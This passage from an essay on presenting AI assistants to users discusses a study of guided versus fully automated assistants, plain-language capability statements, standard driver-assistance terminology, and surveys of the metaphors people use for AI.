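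No participant finished a task with the fully automated assistant. With the guided one, which automated only trivial steps, 11 of the 20 participants finished the spreadsheet tasks and six finished the Figma tasks, although none of them had used Figma before. On average, they completed 88.5% of the spreadsheet work with guidance and 35% with full automation. They made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the automated assistant, mostly to undo or repair what it had done, compared with 89 with the guided one.

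Most participants preferred the guided assistant. Six, mainly men who worked in computer science, preferred full automation. One of them had no interest in learning Figma and said, "I just want to get the work done". These users were comfortable repairing a flawed template. A participant over 55 also liked full automation, because they lacked the patience to experiment. The study wasn't designed to compare men with women or experts with beginners, and with so few people the pattern is only suggestive.

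The result depends a lot on how well the automation worked. The researchers built both assistants and let the automated one fail at times to mirror real products. For example, when asked to colour the quantities above 40 in one column, it might colour the whole sheet. The guided assistant also made mistakes, but users could correct a request before the assistant acted on it. The study therefore shows that guidance is better than unreliable automation, but not what people would choose if the automation nearly always worked.

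This probably explains most of the conflict with Chen and colleagues, whose agent could run its own code and correct some of its errors. But both studies found that people understood the work better when they took part in it, whether or not they got more done.

### Plain words instead of an image

A company could also drop the image and state what the software does, where its limits are and who is responsible for what. For the assistant that answers questions about parental leave, the statement might read:

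> This software drafts answers to staff questions from the documents in the HR policy folder, including any that are out of date. The benefits manager keeps the folder current. Whoever sends an answer must first read the policy it cites. In October we tested it on 200 past questions, and 14 answers were wrong, mostly about part-time staff.

This statement answers all four questions in a few lines, and no metaphor could convey its last sentence. But a company can write such a statement only because the assistant has one job. For a general-purpose assistant, it would have to write a separate statement for each important use, or admit that it hasn't tested most of them.

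Carmakers' names for driver assistance provide a precedent, as six organizations have agreed on common terms that are "simple, specific, and based on system functionality", according to Consumer Reports' *Clearing the Confusion*. The US Department of Transportation endorsed the list in 2020. J.D. Power explains that the terms are meant to appear beside brand names on window stickers and in manuals, not to replace them. Progress has been limited. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) still needed an appendix to match the names in use with the common ones.

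The main objection to offering no metaphor is that people will supply one anyway. McCarthy advises designers to assume that users will see AI as a teammate whatever metaphor the designers intended, because people attribute minds and intentions to machines with very little prompting. If so, a company that offers no metaphor leaves users to find a worse one than it could have offered.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 types. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant at 8%. Others included a genie, a child and a thief. Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a friend or a teacher and less likely to compare it to a computer. Because the survey asked everyone for a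 metaphor, it can't show how many people would have thought of one unprompted.

The variety also weakens the objection. If no type accounts for more than about a tenth of the answers, a company that picks one image can't count on its customers sharing it. A plain statement only has to correct the few beliefs that could cause harm, whatever image customers have in mind. A person who thinks of the assistant as a genie can still learn that nobody has checked the leave policy since March. Shneiderman similarly accepts users calling their computers teammates, as long as designers don't base their work on the idea.

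Plain wording can still influence people less than a more flattering message, as in the AAA Foundation's driving experiment. A company that wants its statement to influence users should put it where they make the decision, such as next to the button that sends the email.
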